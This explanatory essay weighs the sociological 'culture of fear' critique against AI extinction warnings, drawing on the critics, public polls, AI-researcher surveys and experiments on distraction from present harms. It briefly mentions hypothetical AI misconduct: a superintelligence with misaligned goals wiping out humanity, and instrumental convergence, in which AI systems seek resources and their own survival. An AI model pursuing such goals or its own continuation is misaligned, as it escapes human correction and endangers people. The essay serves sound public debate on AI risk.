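# The "culture of fear" critique applied to AI extinction warnings

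## What did Furedi and Glassner argue?

In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and company executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. They declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is the standard example of an AI extinction warning, a public claim that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all people. Critics reply that such warnings exaggerate a speculative danger and that the exaggeration is itself harmful.

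The critique follows a pattern that two sociologists set in the late 1990s. Frank Furedi published *Culture of Fear* in Britain in 1997, and Barry Glassner published *The Culture of Fear* in the United States in 1999. Both thought their societies had developed a culture of fear, a habit of seeing ordinary life and the future mainly in terms of danger, more than the evidence of harm justifies. They wrote about beef, vaccines, crime and angry drivers, not AI, and they disagreed with each other more than their titles suggest.

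Before Furedi and Glassner, the sociologist Stanley Cohen popularised the term "moral panic" in 1972 for a burst of exaggerated public alarm about a group or practice that people see as a threat to society's values. He studied the uproar over fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, at English seaside resorts. Such panics pass, and Furedi and Glassner wanted to know why another one always seemed to follow.

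### Furedi's account

Furedi (2002), in *Culture of Fear*, the revised edition of the 1997 book, began by asking why alarms multiplied in Western societies when people there lived longer and more safely than any earlier generation, and why alarms about quite different things (mobile phones, long flights, strangers near schools) followed the same pattern. As evidence, he cited a count of the phrase "at risk" in British newspapers, which rose from 2,037 uses in 1994 to 18,003 in 2000. His questions don't depend on this ninefold rise, which is weaker evidence than it looks because he took the count from a Reuters database and did not report how much the database had grown.

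Danger alone, he thinks, does not settle how frightened people become. In spiked's *The only thing we have to fear is the ‘culture of fear’ itself*, a 2007 essay for a British online magazine, Furedi took over the criminologist David Garland's phrase "cultural script" for what comes in between: shared rules from which people learn what deserves fear, how much of it to feel and how to show it. Change the script and the same hazard gets a different reception. In December 1962, Furedi points out, smog killed 136 people in London without any great outcry, whereas by the 1990s the public would have ranked such an event with the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl. (One could as well conclude that Londoners in 1962 feared their air too little.)

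Furedi calls the fear this script produces free-floating, because people carry a readiness for alarm from one thing to the next. When the Channel Tunnel opened, British journalists warned first of a mass-casualty accident, then of terrorist bombs, then of rabid animals arriving from France. People already worried about terrorism and rabies before the tunnel existed. He reads the early scares about the internet the same way, as an existing anxiety about children that could just as easily have focused on video games.

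Furedi uses the term "fear entrepreneur" for a person or body that promotes a fear, whether for gain or from conviction. In *The market in fear* (2005), he counted politicians, businesses, journalists, environmental organisations, health officials and advocacy groups among them, all competing for the same public. He mostly doesn't mean the term as an accusation of profiteering. In the spiked essay he faulted the sociologist David Altheide for exaggerating the role of self-interest, and in the book he granted that most consumer and environmental activists believe what they say. He attributed even the millennium bug scare, which earned consultants large fees, to culture more than money. He also wrote in 2005 that politicians cannot create fear out of nothing.

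Furedi likewise argues that journalists amplify or dampen a sense of risk but do not cause it. His best example is a pair of health warnings. In October 1995 a British drug-safety committee announced that certain contraceptive pills carried a risk of blood clots of 30 in 100,000, against 15 in 100,000 for others. Alarming headlines followed. By later reports, some 12 per cent of women stopped taking the pill, and abortion rates rose sharply. The next June a large study linked all the combined pills to breast cancer. The association was still small, but it was stronger than the one with clots, and breast cancer kills far more women. Cancer researchers and family planning organisations had briefed reporters carefully, the coverage stayed neutral, and there was no panic. The example fits Furedi's claim poorly, because British culture can hardly have changed in eight months, while the briefing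 and the headlines did.

Furedi's deeper explanation is that people have lost confidence in what human beings can do. He argued that parties, unions and families had weakened, so people increasingly faced their troubles alone and could take fewer routines for granted. The failure of large political experiments, above all the Soviet Union, had also discredited the idea that people can solve problems by acting together. In his view, this insecurity need not turn into fear if people still believe in solutions. In *How Fear Works* (2018), he shifted his emphasis to moral confusion as the main driver of fear.

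Furedi argues that fear makes people passive. He is hostile to the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of proof is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm, and calls it fatalistic because it leaves people with little to do except hold back. Fear can also do more direct harm, as when immunisation in Britain fell to 85 per cent after a 1998 paper on twelve children suggested that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism. A Finnish study of 1.8 million children found no link, but the scare continued.

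In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie listed seven well-recognised dangers that might wipe out humanity and sixteen that were often overlooked, including disasters involving computers. In his own book, Furedi called this prognosis "a bit eccentric" and saw it as typical of its time. He took it as an example of the habit he later named possibilistic thinking, in which people judge a danger by the worst that could happen. He did not assess how likely the computer disasters were.

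### Glassner's account

Glassner (2018), in *The Culture of Fear*, the enlarged edition of his 1999 book, asks more narrowly why Americans fear the wrong things. He answers that some people benefit from those fears. In the introduction, which New Savanna's *We Live in a Culture of Fear* (2012) excerpts, he writes that "immense power and money" await anyone who can play on the public's moral insecurities. In an interview with the website BuzzFlash, he named beneficiaries including television news programmes, politicians, makers of antibacterial soap and agents who sell houses in gated communities.

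Much of Glassner's book is a catalogue of techniques, and the coverage of road rage shows most of them. American news programmes of the mid-1990s used anecdotes to present road rage as a spreading menace. A reporter would remind viewers that they too got honked at, then interview a man whom another driver had shot in the face. One Los Angeles Times article described the Pacific Northwest as plagued by road rage, but twenty-two paragraphs passed before it mentioned that road rage had killed five people there in five years. Reporters also liked to cite an American Automobile Association figure showing that violent incidents had risen by more than 50 per cent. Glassner found that the count had gone from 1,129 incidents nationwide in 1990 to 1,800 in 1996. The association blamed angry drivers for 218 of the roughly 250,000 road deaths in America between 1990 and 1997, fewer than one in a thousand.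 Glassner also doubts that the rise was real, because the association compiled its count from newspaper, police and insurance reports, and the more people talked about road rage, the more collisions they filed under that name.

The technique Glassner cares about most is misdirection, which magicians use to draw the audience's attention away from the trick. While reporters covered road rage, drunk drivers were killing far more people. Glassner puts the ratio at about 85 to one, which understates his case because he compares roughly 17,000 drunk-driving deaths in a single year with some 200 road-rage deaths over about seven years. Over equal periods, the ratio is more than 500 to one. He had at first thought that small scares might help people address parts of problems that overwhelmed them. A public overwhelmed by the number of guns, for example, might at least act on guns in cars. He gave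 up that idea because coverage of road rage hardly mentioned guns or crowded roads and focused on the psychology of disturbed individuals.

Glassner's example of isolated incidents presented as trends is youth crime. In a 2005 lecture reported in The Austin Chronicle's *In Person*, he recalled that in the late 1990s the former education secretary William Bennett was predicting a wave of immoral young "superpredators". When asked, American adults guessed that young people committed 50 per cent of violent crime, nearly four times the actual figure of 13 per cent. Youth violence was falling at the time and continued to fall. The two percentages show that people were wrong about who commits violent crime, but not why. Glassner's argument that the news was to blame rests on the coverage he collected and on the plausible assumption that viewers believed it.

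Glassner draws on the anthropologist Mary Douglas to explain why fear of young criminals caught on rather than fear of some other danger. In her view, every society has an almost unlimited supply of dangers to choose from, and people single out those that offend their basic moral principles or give them grounds to criticise groups and institutions they already dislike. Her argument explains why some dangers get attention, but it doesn't show how large those dangers are. People may single out a threat because it lets them attack an industry they resent, and the threat may still be real.

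### Where they part, and what both need

Furedi attributes public fear to the culture as a whole, while Glassner attributes it to particular actors. If Glassner is right, better reporting should correct a false fear, because the fear depends on people who keep promoting it. But if Furedi is right, correcting it achieves little, since the public will soon be alarmed about something else.

They also disagree about false alarms. Glassner thinks they usually hide a real problem that nobody is warning about, such as poverty, guns or a failing health system. Asked around 2003 how to think about terrorism, he told BuzzFlash that 42,900 people had died in motor vehicle accidents in 2001, compared with 3,547 in terrorist attacks worldwide, and advised parents to make sure their children wear bicycle helmets. Furedi distrusts most alarms, whoever raises them, and dislikes this kind of substitution.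 When a British charity pointed out in 2001 that strangers very rarely abduct children, and then warned that the greatest danger to a young child lies in the home, he complained that it had swapped one scare for another. He does sometimes argue as Glassner does. The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he wrote that Western culture teaches people to fear the wrong things, which is very nearly Glassner's subtitle.

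Glassner and Furedi differ on climate change. The publisher's description of Glassner's 2018 edition lists it among the true threats that false fears distract from. Furedi wrote in 2005 that global warming had replaced the millennium bug as the drama in society's "fear-script". Both men know how scares work, but that knowledge evidently did not determine whether they saw climate change as a real threat. Furedi himself had observed that writers on panics tend to see them only in the other side's campaigns, with liberals seeing them in campaigns about crime and conservatives in campaigns about the environment.

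Judging whether a fear is exaggerated requires a measure of the danger that does not depend on the people who are afraid or the people who frighten them. Glassner tells people to ask for the "real probability of danger", and his chapter on road rage shows why the measure has to be independent, since the scare had influenced the statistics. Furedi also calculates the risk when it helps his case. Toxic shock syndrome, a rare bacterial illness that frightened many women off tampons, struck about twenty people a year in Britain. He allows that tampons might account for half of those cases, divides ten by the 14 million women who used them, and gets odds of one in 1.4 million. Elsewhere he prefers to ask what a fear reveals about the society that has it. That is a reasonable question for a sociologist, but answering it cannot show that the fear is exaggerated.

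### Is the critique alarmist itself?

Early critics accused both Glassner and Furedi of the alarmism they criticized. In Salon's *Fighting fear with fear* (1999), the reviewer complained that Glassner exposed alarmist journalism "with nearly the same alarm", countered statistics with more statistics, and warned readers to doubt their inflated fears "before they destroy us". The sociologist Matthew David made a similar criticism of Furedi in a letter to Times Higher Education. He wrote that Furedi accuses fear entrepreneurs of being loose with the evidence to raise their profiles, but then picks extreme cases to stir up a moral panic about moral panics.

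Glassner's best defence is that he never opposed alarm in itself. Through the 1980s and early 1990s, American journalists, prompted by the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, covered drunk driving heavily and soberly. Alcohol-related road deaths fell by 31 per cent between 1982 and 1995, and Glassner cites studies in which death rates fell twice as fast in years of heavy coverage as in years of light coverage. He credits the attention with new laws, police checkpoints and the custom of the designated driver. On this view, a warning in proportion to a measured danger saves lives. A warning about misplaced fear can meet the same test if there is evidence that the fear is misplaced and does damage.

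In the spiked essay, Furedi conceded that nobody has shown that people are more afraid than their grandparents were, or that they feel fear more intensely. "Maybe it has; maybe it has not," he wrote of the quantity of fear. He maintained that its role has changed, and that people now use fear as a frame for making sense of all sorts of experience. This answers much of David's charge, because Furedi can hardly be spreading panic about the growth of fear if he doesn't say it is growing. But it also considerably weakens a book whose first chapter is titled "The Explosion of Risks". And it doesn't support the claim that fear makes people passive, which is a claim about harm and needs the kind of evidence Furedi demands from everyone else who says that something is dangerous.

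## How do critics apply the argument to AI extinction warnings?

Neither Furedi nor Glassner seems to have published anything of note on AI extinction warnings. Other people have applied the argument to AI, but most name neither man. Those who do cite a sociologist tend to cite Cohen, perhaps because the warnings reached the public suddenly in the spring of 2023 and so looked more like the moral panics he described than a lasting condition of the culture.

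Cohen's concept of moral panic reached AI partly through the American policy analyst Adam Thierer. His law review article about the internet, *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013), defined a technopanic as a moral panic about a particular technology. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), a report for the Abundance Institute, applied the word to AI without citing Furedi or Glassner.

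Arguments from culture also appear occasionally in debates about AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments from these debates, lists only two speakers who said that fiction and culture shape the fear of AI. A third compared talk of doom to a new religion, and a fourth attributed it to male anxiety about status. Six speakers argued the opposite, that complacency and denial are delaying work on safety.

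### Lost agency

Norman Lewis, a visiting research fellow at the think tank MCC Brussels, comes closest to Furedi's own reasoning. His 2023 essay for spiked, *The problem with AI apocalypticism*, doesn't mention Furedi, though the magazine had published Furedi's essay on fear sixteen years earlier. Lewis asked why intelligent people could imagine only the worst of a remarkable technology. He answered that their fear has little to do with the technology and comes from an elite that has stopped believing in human agency and sees a world in which "machines are agents, while humans are passive objects".

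Lewis accuses the warners of technological determinism, the belief that technology alone decides how society develops. He argues that technologies have changed society only when people adopted them and adapted them to their needs, so a story in which AI just happens to humanity leaves out everyone who would have to build it and put it to work. He also thinks this helplessness is new. He regards earlier visions like Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots wipe out humanity, as exceptions in societies that still expected people to take responsibility for the future. He contrasts them with Vasily Grossman, who, even after the Second World War, imagined an electronic machine that would write poems and remember a mother's tenderness. From the philosopher Hannah Arendt he takes the worry that a theory of human beings as objects may come true if enough people live by it, since people who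 expect to be at AI's mercy may stop trying to direct it.

Lewis's historical evidence is limited to a contrast between one hopeful novelist and Čapek, Fritz Lang and Isaac Asimov. A reader could as easily conclude from that sample that pessimism about robots was normal in the twentieth century.

The argument about agency is better, but it fits badly with what the people issuing the warnings asked for. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Nobody who thinks that people cannot choose would make such a request. Lewis reports the letter and then complains that politicians are rushing to regulate, which is a complaint about too much action. He could answer, as Furedi does about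 precaution, that holding back is a poor form of agency. That's a fair point, but it makes the dispute about which choice people should make.

Some people who warn of extinction do sound like Lewis's description. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that survival was "unattainable" and that his institute would help humanity die with a little more dignity. Within a year, however, he was calling for an active, if highly contestable, response: an international halt to large training runs, with airstrikes on any data centre that broke it.

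Lewis also asks why a superhuman intelligence would want to destroy humanity. He thinks the people issuing the warnings fear a sentient machine, but some of them explicitly do not. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute and thinks a superintelligence that wiped out humanity would probably do so "because it turned competent, with goals misaligned with ours", not because it became evil or conscious.

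Lewis's picture of AI is also badly out of date. He described ChatGPT as a machine that regurgitates language without understanding a word, and he scoffed at the idea that such systems were a short step from acting independently. AI systems now carry out long tasks on their own and solve research problems that people had failed to solve. This weakens his cultural argument as well as his technical one. Calling machines agents is no longer a sign of lost faith in humanity when they do act independently, because the speaker may just be describing them.

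### Fear that pays

Many critics answer Glassner's question of who gains from the fear by pointing to the companies building AI. In the week of the Center for AI Safety's statement, Harkness (2023) presented this idea in the magazine UnHerd as a recipe: find an entrepreneur with a ground-breaking product, get them to call it dangerous, and award bonus points if they do it in an open letter.

The Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant argued that a company whose selling point is fearsome power need not worry about frightening customers away. A carmaker would lose its customers if it announced that its cars might kill everyone, but an AI system powerful enough to end civilisation would presumably also be powerful enough to do useful work for a business. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described his worst case as "lights out for all of us", he was also telling people how much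 he thought his technology might be able to do.

In a PBS interview carried by Iowa PBS, the computer scientist Cal Newport said that warnings make a company's technology seem more important, so people care less about its exact revenue when it might be making the most powerful tool ever built. He thought the warnings also helped companies recruit top engineers in San Francisco. Newport was angry about this communication strategy and said it "has to stop", but he said he didn't know which motive mattered most.

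Weiss-Blatt and colleagues call this "AI Panic Marketing" and give two examples from July 2023. On the day the AI company Anthropic launched its chatbot Claude 2, The New York Times ran a profile of the company full of its employees' worries about doom. OpenAI announced a team to control superintelligence, said the technology could lead to human extinction, and pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to the problem. The AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury objected that companies that talk this way present themselves as the only ones able to deal with the danger they are creating. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the extinction statement a media stunt that makes the technology look more powerful than it is and distracts from present harms.

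These examples show that fear and publicity can go together, but not that the companies invented the fear. A motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false. A drug company that profits from warnings about a disease may be right about the disease. Such a motive is a reason to give a company's word less weight and to look for people who don't have that motive.

Some prominent warnings have come from outside the AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make current AI possible, left Google in May 2023 and warned that digital intelligence might surpass human intelligence. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor and another pioneer of the field, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. The idea is also older than the companies. John Leslie included disasters involving computers in his list of threats to humanity in 1996, so marketing may help explain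 why the warning spread, but not where it came from.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, has a second category, "Panic-as-a-Business", for those who issue warnings but have nothing to sell. It includes organisations that want all resources to go towards preventing an AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with the effective altruism movement, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on training people to fight "rogue AI". The Future of Life Institute received $665.8 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network. Funding on this scale helps explain how a small group became so prominent.

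If critics suspect both people who sell AI and people who want to stop it of self-interest, they can dismiss almost any warning. The same suspicion would apply to the critics, since think tanks that oppose regulation also have donors. Furedi mostly avoided this problem because he was willing to believe that the people he called fear entrepreneurs meant what they said.

Interviews with signatories provide stronger evidence for the critics' case. The researchers Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. Most said they did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter described, and one admitted to not having read all of it. Many cared more about problems that AI was already causing. Fewer experts therefore feared extinction than the number of signatures suggests. Such misunderstandings are much less likely with the Center for AI Safety's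 statement, which is one sentence long.

### Panic and bad law

A third group of critics worries mainly about what frightened politicians will do. Thierer described the process in 2013, borrowing the term "threat inflation" from foreign policy studies for an attempt by elites to raise more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". In his account, journalists and advocates inflate a threat, the public demands action, and lawmakers act before anyone has checked the facts.

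His best example is the panic over online pornography in 1995. Time magazine ran a cover story based largely on a study by Martin Rimm, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who reported that 83.5 per cent of online images were pornographic. Other researchers discredited the study within weeks, but members of Congress had already quoted Rimm's figures, and they soon passed the Communications Decency Act. In 2006, 410 members of the House of Representatives voted, out of fear of online predators, for a bill to ban social networking sites from schools and libraries. A federal study had already found that only 115 of an estimated 150,200 child abductions fitted the image of a stranger taking a child far away.

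These cases show how fast a scare can reach a legislature, but they are weaker evidence that scares lead to lasting bad laws. The 2006 bill died in the Senate, and in 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the main provisions of the law that came out of the 1995 panic. Thierer also describes a scare about radio tags in the early 2000s, when several states considered privacy bills but passed none.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues fear that things will go worse with AI. They argue that politicians regulate whichever harm seems most prominent, and that fear has produced some of the worst measures in American history, including the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. They also blame fear of nuclear weapons for decades of lost nuclear power. They cite the growing number of AI bills as a sign of the pressure on politicians. The count rose from just over 90 in mid-2023 to nearly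 600 in the states and nearly 100 in Congress by April 2024.

The proposed remedies alarm the three authors most. The investor Ian Hogarth, whom the British government later chose to lead its AI taskforce, had proposed confining the most advanced research to a single secure facility and outlawing it everywhere else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested in 2019 that preventing civilisation from destroying itself might require worldwide surveillance. They argue that anyone who takes extinction seriously should take global totalitarianism seriously too. They recall that Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that human life would end before the century did unless a single government held all the major weapons, but humanity survived without such a government.

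This is a strong argument against world government, but it is not evidence that the danger is small. The nuclear comparison also supports their case less than they suppose. They say the world has managed nuclear weapons voluntarily, but it has also relied on binding treaties and international inspectors, which are roughly what many advocates of AI regulation want.

Fear of extinction had produced little of the law they describe. They concede that most governments had not yet acted on the sweeping proposals. Italy suspended ChatGPT for a month over privacy, and two American senators wrote to Meta about spam, fraud and malware. The counts of bills cover AI legislation in general, so they give little indication of how much of it came from fear of extinction.

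A charge of threat inflation also needs an estimate of the threat. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues mostly list signs of a technopanic, such as religious language, allusions to *The Terminator* and calls for sweeping regulation, but people warning of a real danger might show all of these. They come closest to an estimate when they argue that, if the world has coped with nuclear weapons, it is much more likely to cope with a technology that isn't a weapon. They then add that they are not comparing the two risks. In an earlier Techdirt article, *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, Weiss-Blatt objected that the pause letter used rhetorical questions and gave no evidence for its central claim. That complaint is fairer, because people who demand a moratorium owe the public an argument for it.

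The three authors have policy commitments. Thierer was arguing against anticipatory regulation long before ChatGPT, preferring education, experiment and resilience, and in 2013 he made much the same case about online privacy, cybersecurity and media mergers. In 2024 he and his colleagues asked for innovation-friendly policy based on "actual harms, not hypothetical ones". They allow that algorithms can pose real threats and that many critics of AI are level-headed. Their commitments don't prove them wrong, just as the companies' profits don't prove the warnings wrong. But if governments acted only on actual harms, they could not act on a risk of extinction, however strong the evidence for it.

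The American political writer Michael Lind draws on a more recent precedent, Covid, in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026). He argues that people on both sides mistakenly treat AI as one technology, when it is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security. He rejects both industry self-regulation and a comprehensive new regulatory regime, and wants governments to rely mainly on existing law, modified where necessary.

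The pandemic killed millions of people, so the comparison with Covid can be used to argue against a rushed response but hardly against the warning itself. Lind also overstates his support. He presents Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as agreeing that existing laws are adequate with modifications, but in the post he quotes, she wrote that new efforts "can and must" go ahead alongside enforcement of the old laws. Sector-by-sector laws are suited to harms that stay within one sector, but the extinction warnings concern systems that might act across all sectors.

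Other critics point to past panics. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the alarm about AI as the latest in a series in which every earlier alarm proved wrong.

### When the makers raise the alarm

In Cohen's account of a moral panic, the media sensationalise a fairly minor incident, public figures condemn the people involved, experts diagnose the problem, and the authorities introduce measures that often outlast the panic. The people everyone fears, whom Cohen calls "folk devils", usually belong to a marginal group and did not seek the attention.

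AI researcher Sasha Luccioni and philosopher Travis LaCroix argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) that AI breaks this pattern in two ways. The main promoters of the fear are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the leading AI companies, and people fear an imagined, superhuman version of commercial software rather than a group of human beings. Luccioni and LaCroix call this an inverted panic and think it serves as marketing, because a company that says its product could destroy civilisation is also claiming that the product is powerful and inevitable.

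As evidence, critics point out that AI companies warn of catastrophe while demanding huge amounts of capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental oversight so that they can build faster than their rivals. This is telling, but it doesn't settle whether the fear is sincere. Someone who dreaded AI and believed a less careful rival would build it anyway might well behave the same way.

The inversion also removes one of the usual reasons for doubting a panic. In the classic cases, the accusers often knew little about what they condemned, and a sceptic could side with people who knew more. With AI, some of the best-informed people are raising the alarm. People normally treat a manufacturer's admission that its product is dangerous as good evidence, because the admission goes against the manufacturer's interests. Luccioni and LaCroix therefore have to show that the admission benefits AI companies,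 so their diagnosis depends on the marketing argument, which does not explain the warnings from Hinton, Bengio or the nonprofits that published both open letters in 2023.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues think fear threatens the AI industry with crippling laws, but Luccioni and LaCroix think it enriches the industry. In their view, even protesters who attack "AI" as a single menace help the companies by making a jumble of different products look like one powerful force. Lind also denies that there is one AI to regulate, but he mainly wants to avoid a new regulatory regime, while Luccioni and LaCroix want to hold companies accountable.

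The critics define a moral panic as public outrage that far exceeds the objective harm. They can apply the term to fear of AI extinction only because they already regard superhuman AI as fictional, which Hinton and Bengio dispute.

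## Does the evidence show that fear of AI extinction is manufactured or harmful?

If fear of AI extinction is excessive and harmful, studies should find that public alarm exceeds the danger, that news coverage causes the alarm, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, and that frightened people become passive. Researchers have studied some of these predictions much better than others.

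### Does the fear exceed the danger?

Many Americans tell pollsters they worry about AI ending humanity, but how many depends heavily on the question. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38 per cent of adults were very concerned, and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The words "could potentially" make concern easy to report, since someone who puts the chance at one in fifty could still be very concerned. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,112 adults about AI actually causing the end of the human race, 43 per cent were concerned, including 16 per cent who were very concerned. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports the lowest figure, from a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the American magazine The Argument in May and June 2026. In that poll,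 27 per cent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

Some of these differences may come from sampling. YouGov recruits from people who volunteer for its panel. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys and leaves out polls of this kind because they can be badly biased. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. This shows a general and growing unease about AI, but most of it may not be about extinction.

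More people worry about familiar harms than about extinction. Early in 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adults about the effects of technology in general, and 41 per cent were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 84 per cent who were concerned about misinformation and 83 per cent about privacy. In March, seven in ten Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would cut jobs. When Quinnipiac made people choose in September, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten of 2,140 adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, about as many as wanted it to protect workers, but people can want AI kept under control for many reasons other than fear of extinction.

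For a measure of the danger itself, people on both sides usually turn to AI researchers. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 of them. One question asked how probable it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the result: among the 1,321 who answered, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very high figures. Three years is a long time in AI, but researchers still rely on this survey. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), for which researchers put the same question to 241 language models, uses it as the human benchmark. (The models' 10 per cent adds little, since they learned from what people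 had written about the subject.)

The median researcher's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of extinction would be reason enough for concern, so the 73 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll who are concerned don't appear to be panicking. But the 27 per cent who think extinction is likely put the risk far higher than the typical researcher does, because "likely" normally means a better than even chance. This gap is the critics' best support for the claim that fear exceeds the danger.

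Some people building AI give figures that high, though not for the same question. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

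Critics also doubt that the 2023 survey represents the field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he objected to how its questions framed the subject. If sceptics stay away and worried researchers reply, the average answer rises. In an extreme case of this self-selection, organisers put a slightly reworded version of the question to the audience before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, and the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. Most of that audience had presumably come because the subject already worried them.

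The main rival survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), found less alarm. A team at University College London questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers around the world. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 77 per cent were concerned about misinformation, 65 per cent about the use of personal data without consent and 59 per cent about cybercrime. More than half thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9 per cent thought the opposite. In a summary titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Karanam answers that the survey "suggests not".

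But this sample has problems too. AI Impacts points out in its methodology *FAQ* that 4 per cent of the people the London team approached responded, against 15 per cent for its own survey, and that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed forms. AI Impacts is defending its own work, but these are fair points. The two results also conflict less than the headlines imply, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

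People who know how to build AI may not be good judges of whether it will kill everyone. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means to them, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Their unfamiliarity may explain their lack of concern, or they may not have studied these ideas because they found them implausible.

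The critics are therefore in a weaker position than Glassner was when he showed that Americans overestimated youth crime. He could compare public estimates with crime statistics. No comparable statistics exist for human extinction, because the count would stay at zero until the forecast came true. Expert opinion is only another forecast, and the warnings may have influenced it, much as talk of road rage influenced the insurance reports. The surveys can show that some of the public is gloomier than most researchers, but not that either group is wrong.

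### Did the media produce the fear?

If Glassner's explanation holds for AI, heavy, anecdotal coverage of extinction should have come before public alarm. Few studies measure how much AI coverage concerns extinction, and the better-known work on AI in the press is old. In a 2017 paper, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed thirty years of New York Times articles and found more optimism than pessimism about AI throughout, although worry about losing control of it had grown. Their data end more than six years before the open letters of 2023.

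The recent paper *Why They Disagree* used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions from interviews on one podcast, Lex Fridman's. About 11 per cent (209) concerned existential risk, compared with 120 on jobs and 98 on human relationships. Of those 209, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic, so listeners heard disagreement about extinction more than uniform alarm. The pessimists also gave slightly more premises for their conclusions than the optimists did, whereas Glassner faulted reporters for stoking fear of road rage with little support. However, long interviews, many of them with scientists and technology executives, are a poor guide to television news.

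Media coverage can raise concern. In experiments by two political scientists in Zurich, people who read headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophe became more worried about one. That supports the mechanism Glassner describes, but it doesn't show how much of the existing fear came from headlines.

A single wave of scary stories also can't easily explain the trend in opinion. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while concern among conservatives hardly moved, from 45 to 44 per cent, even though both groups lived through the same warnings. Glassner could still blame the media, since the two groups follow different news outlets, but Mary Douglas's idea that people fear what they already have reason to dislike fits at least as well.

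Differences between countries give some support to Furedi's explanation that culture decides what people fear. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries, while people in Western countries expressed high levels of worry. Extinction would affect every country, so the danger of it cannot explain this difference. Culture could explain it, but so could people's jobs or how much they trust their governments.

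### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru argue that speculation about future catastrophe diverts attention from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Researchers have tested this objection more directly than any other made against AI extinction warnings. The diversion would be explained by a psychological theory that people have a "finite pool of worry", which Elke Weber and others have applied to climate change. According to the theory, people who become more worried about one danger worry less about others.

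Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which guards against choosing a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some read about its immediate effects on society, and others about its benefits. All of them then said how much various AI risks concerned them.

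The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones, the same order that YouGov found. With a sample this large, Hoes and Gilardi would probably have detected a sizeable loss of concern. Similarly, when Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British residents in 2019 and again in June 2020, they found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about climate change.

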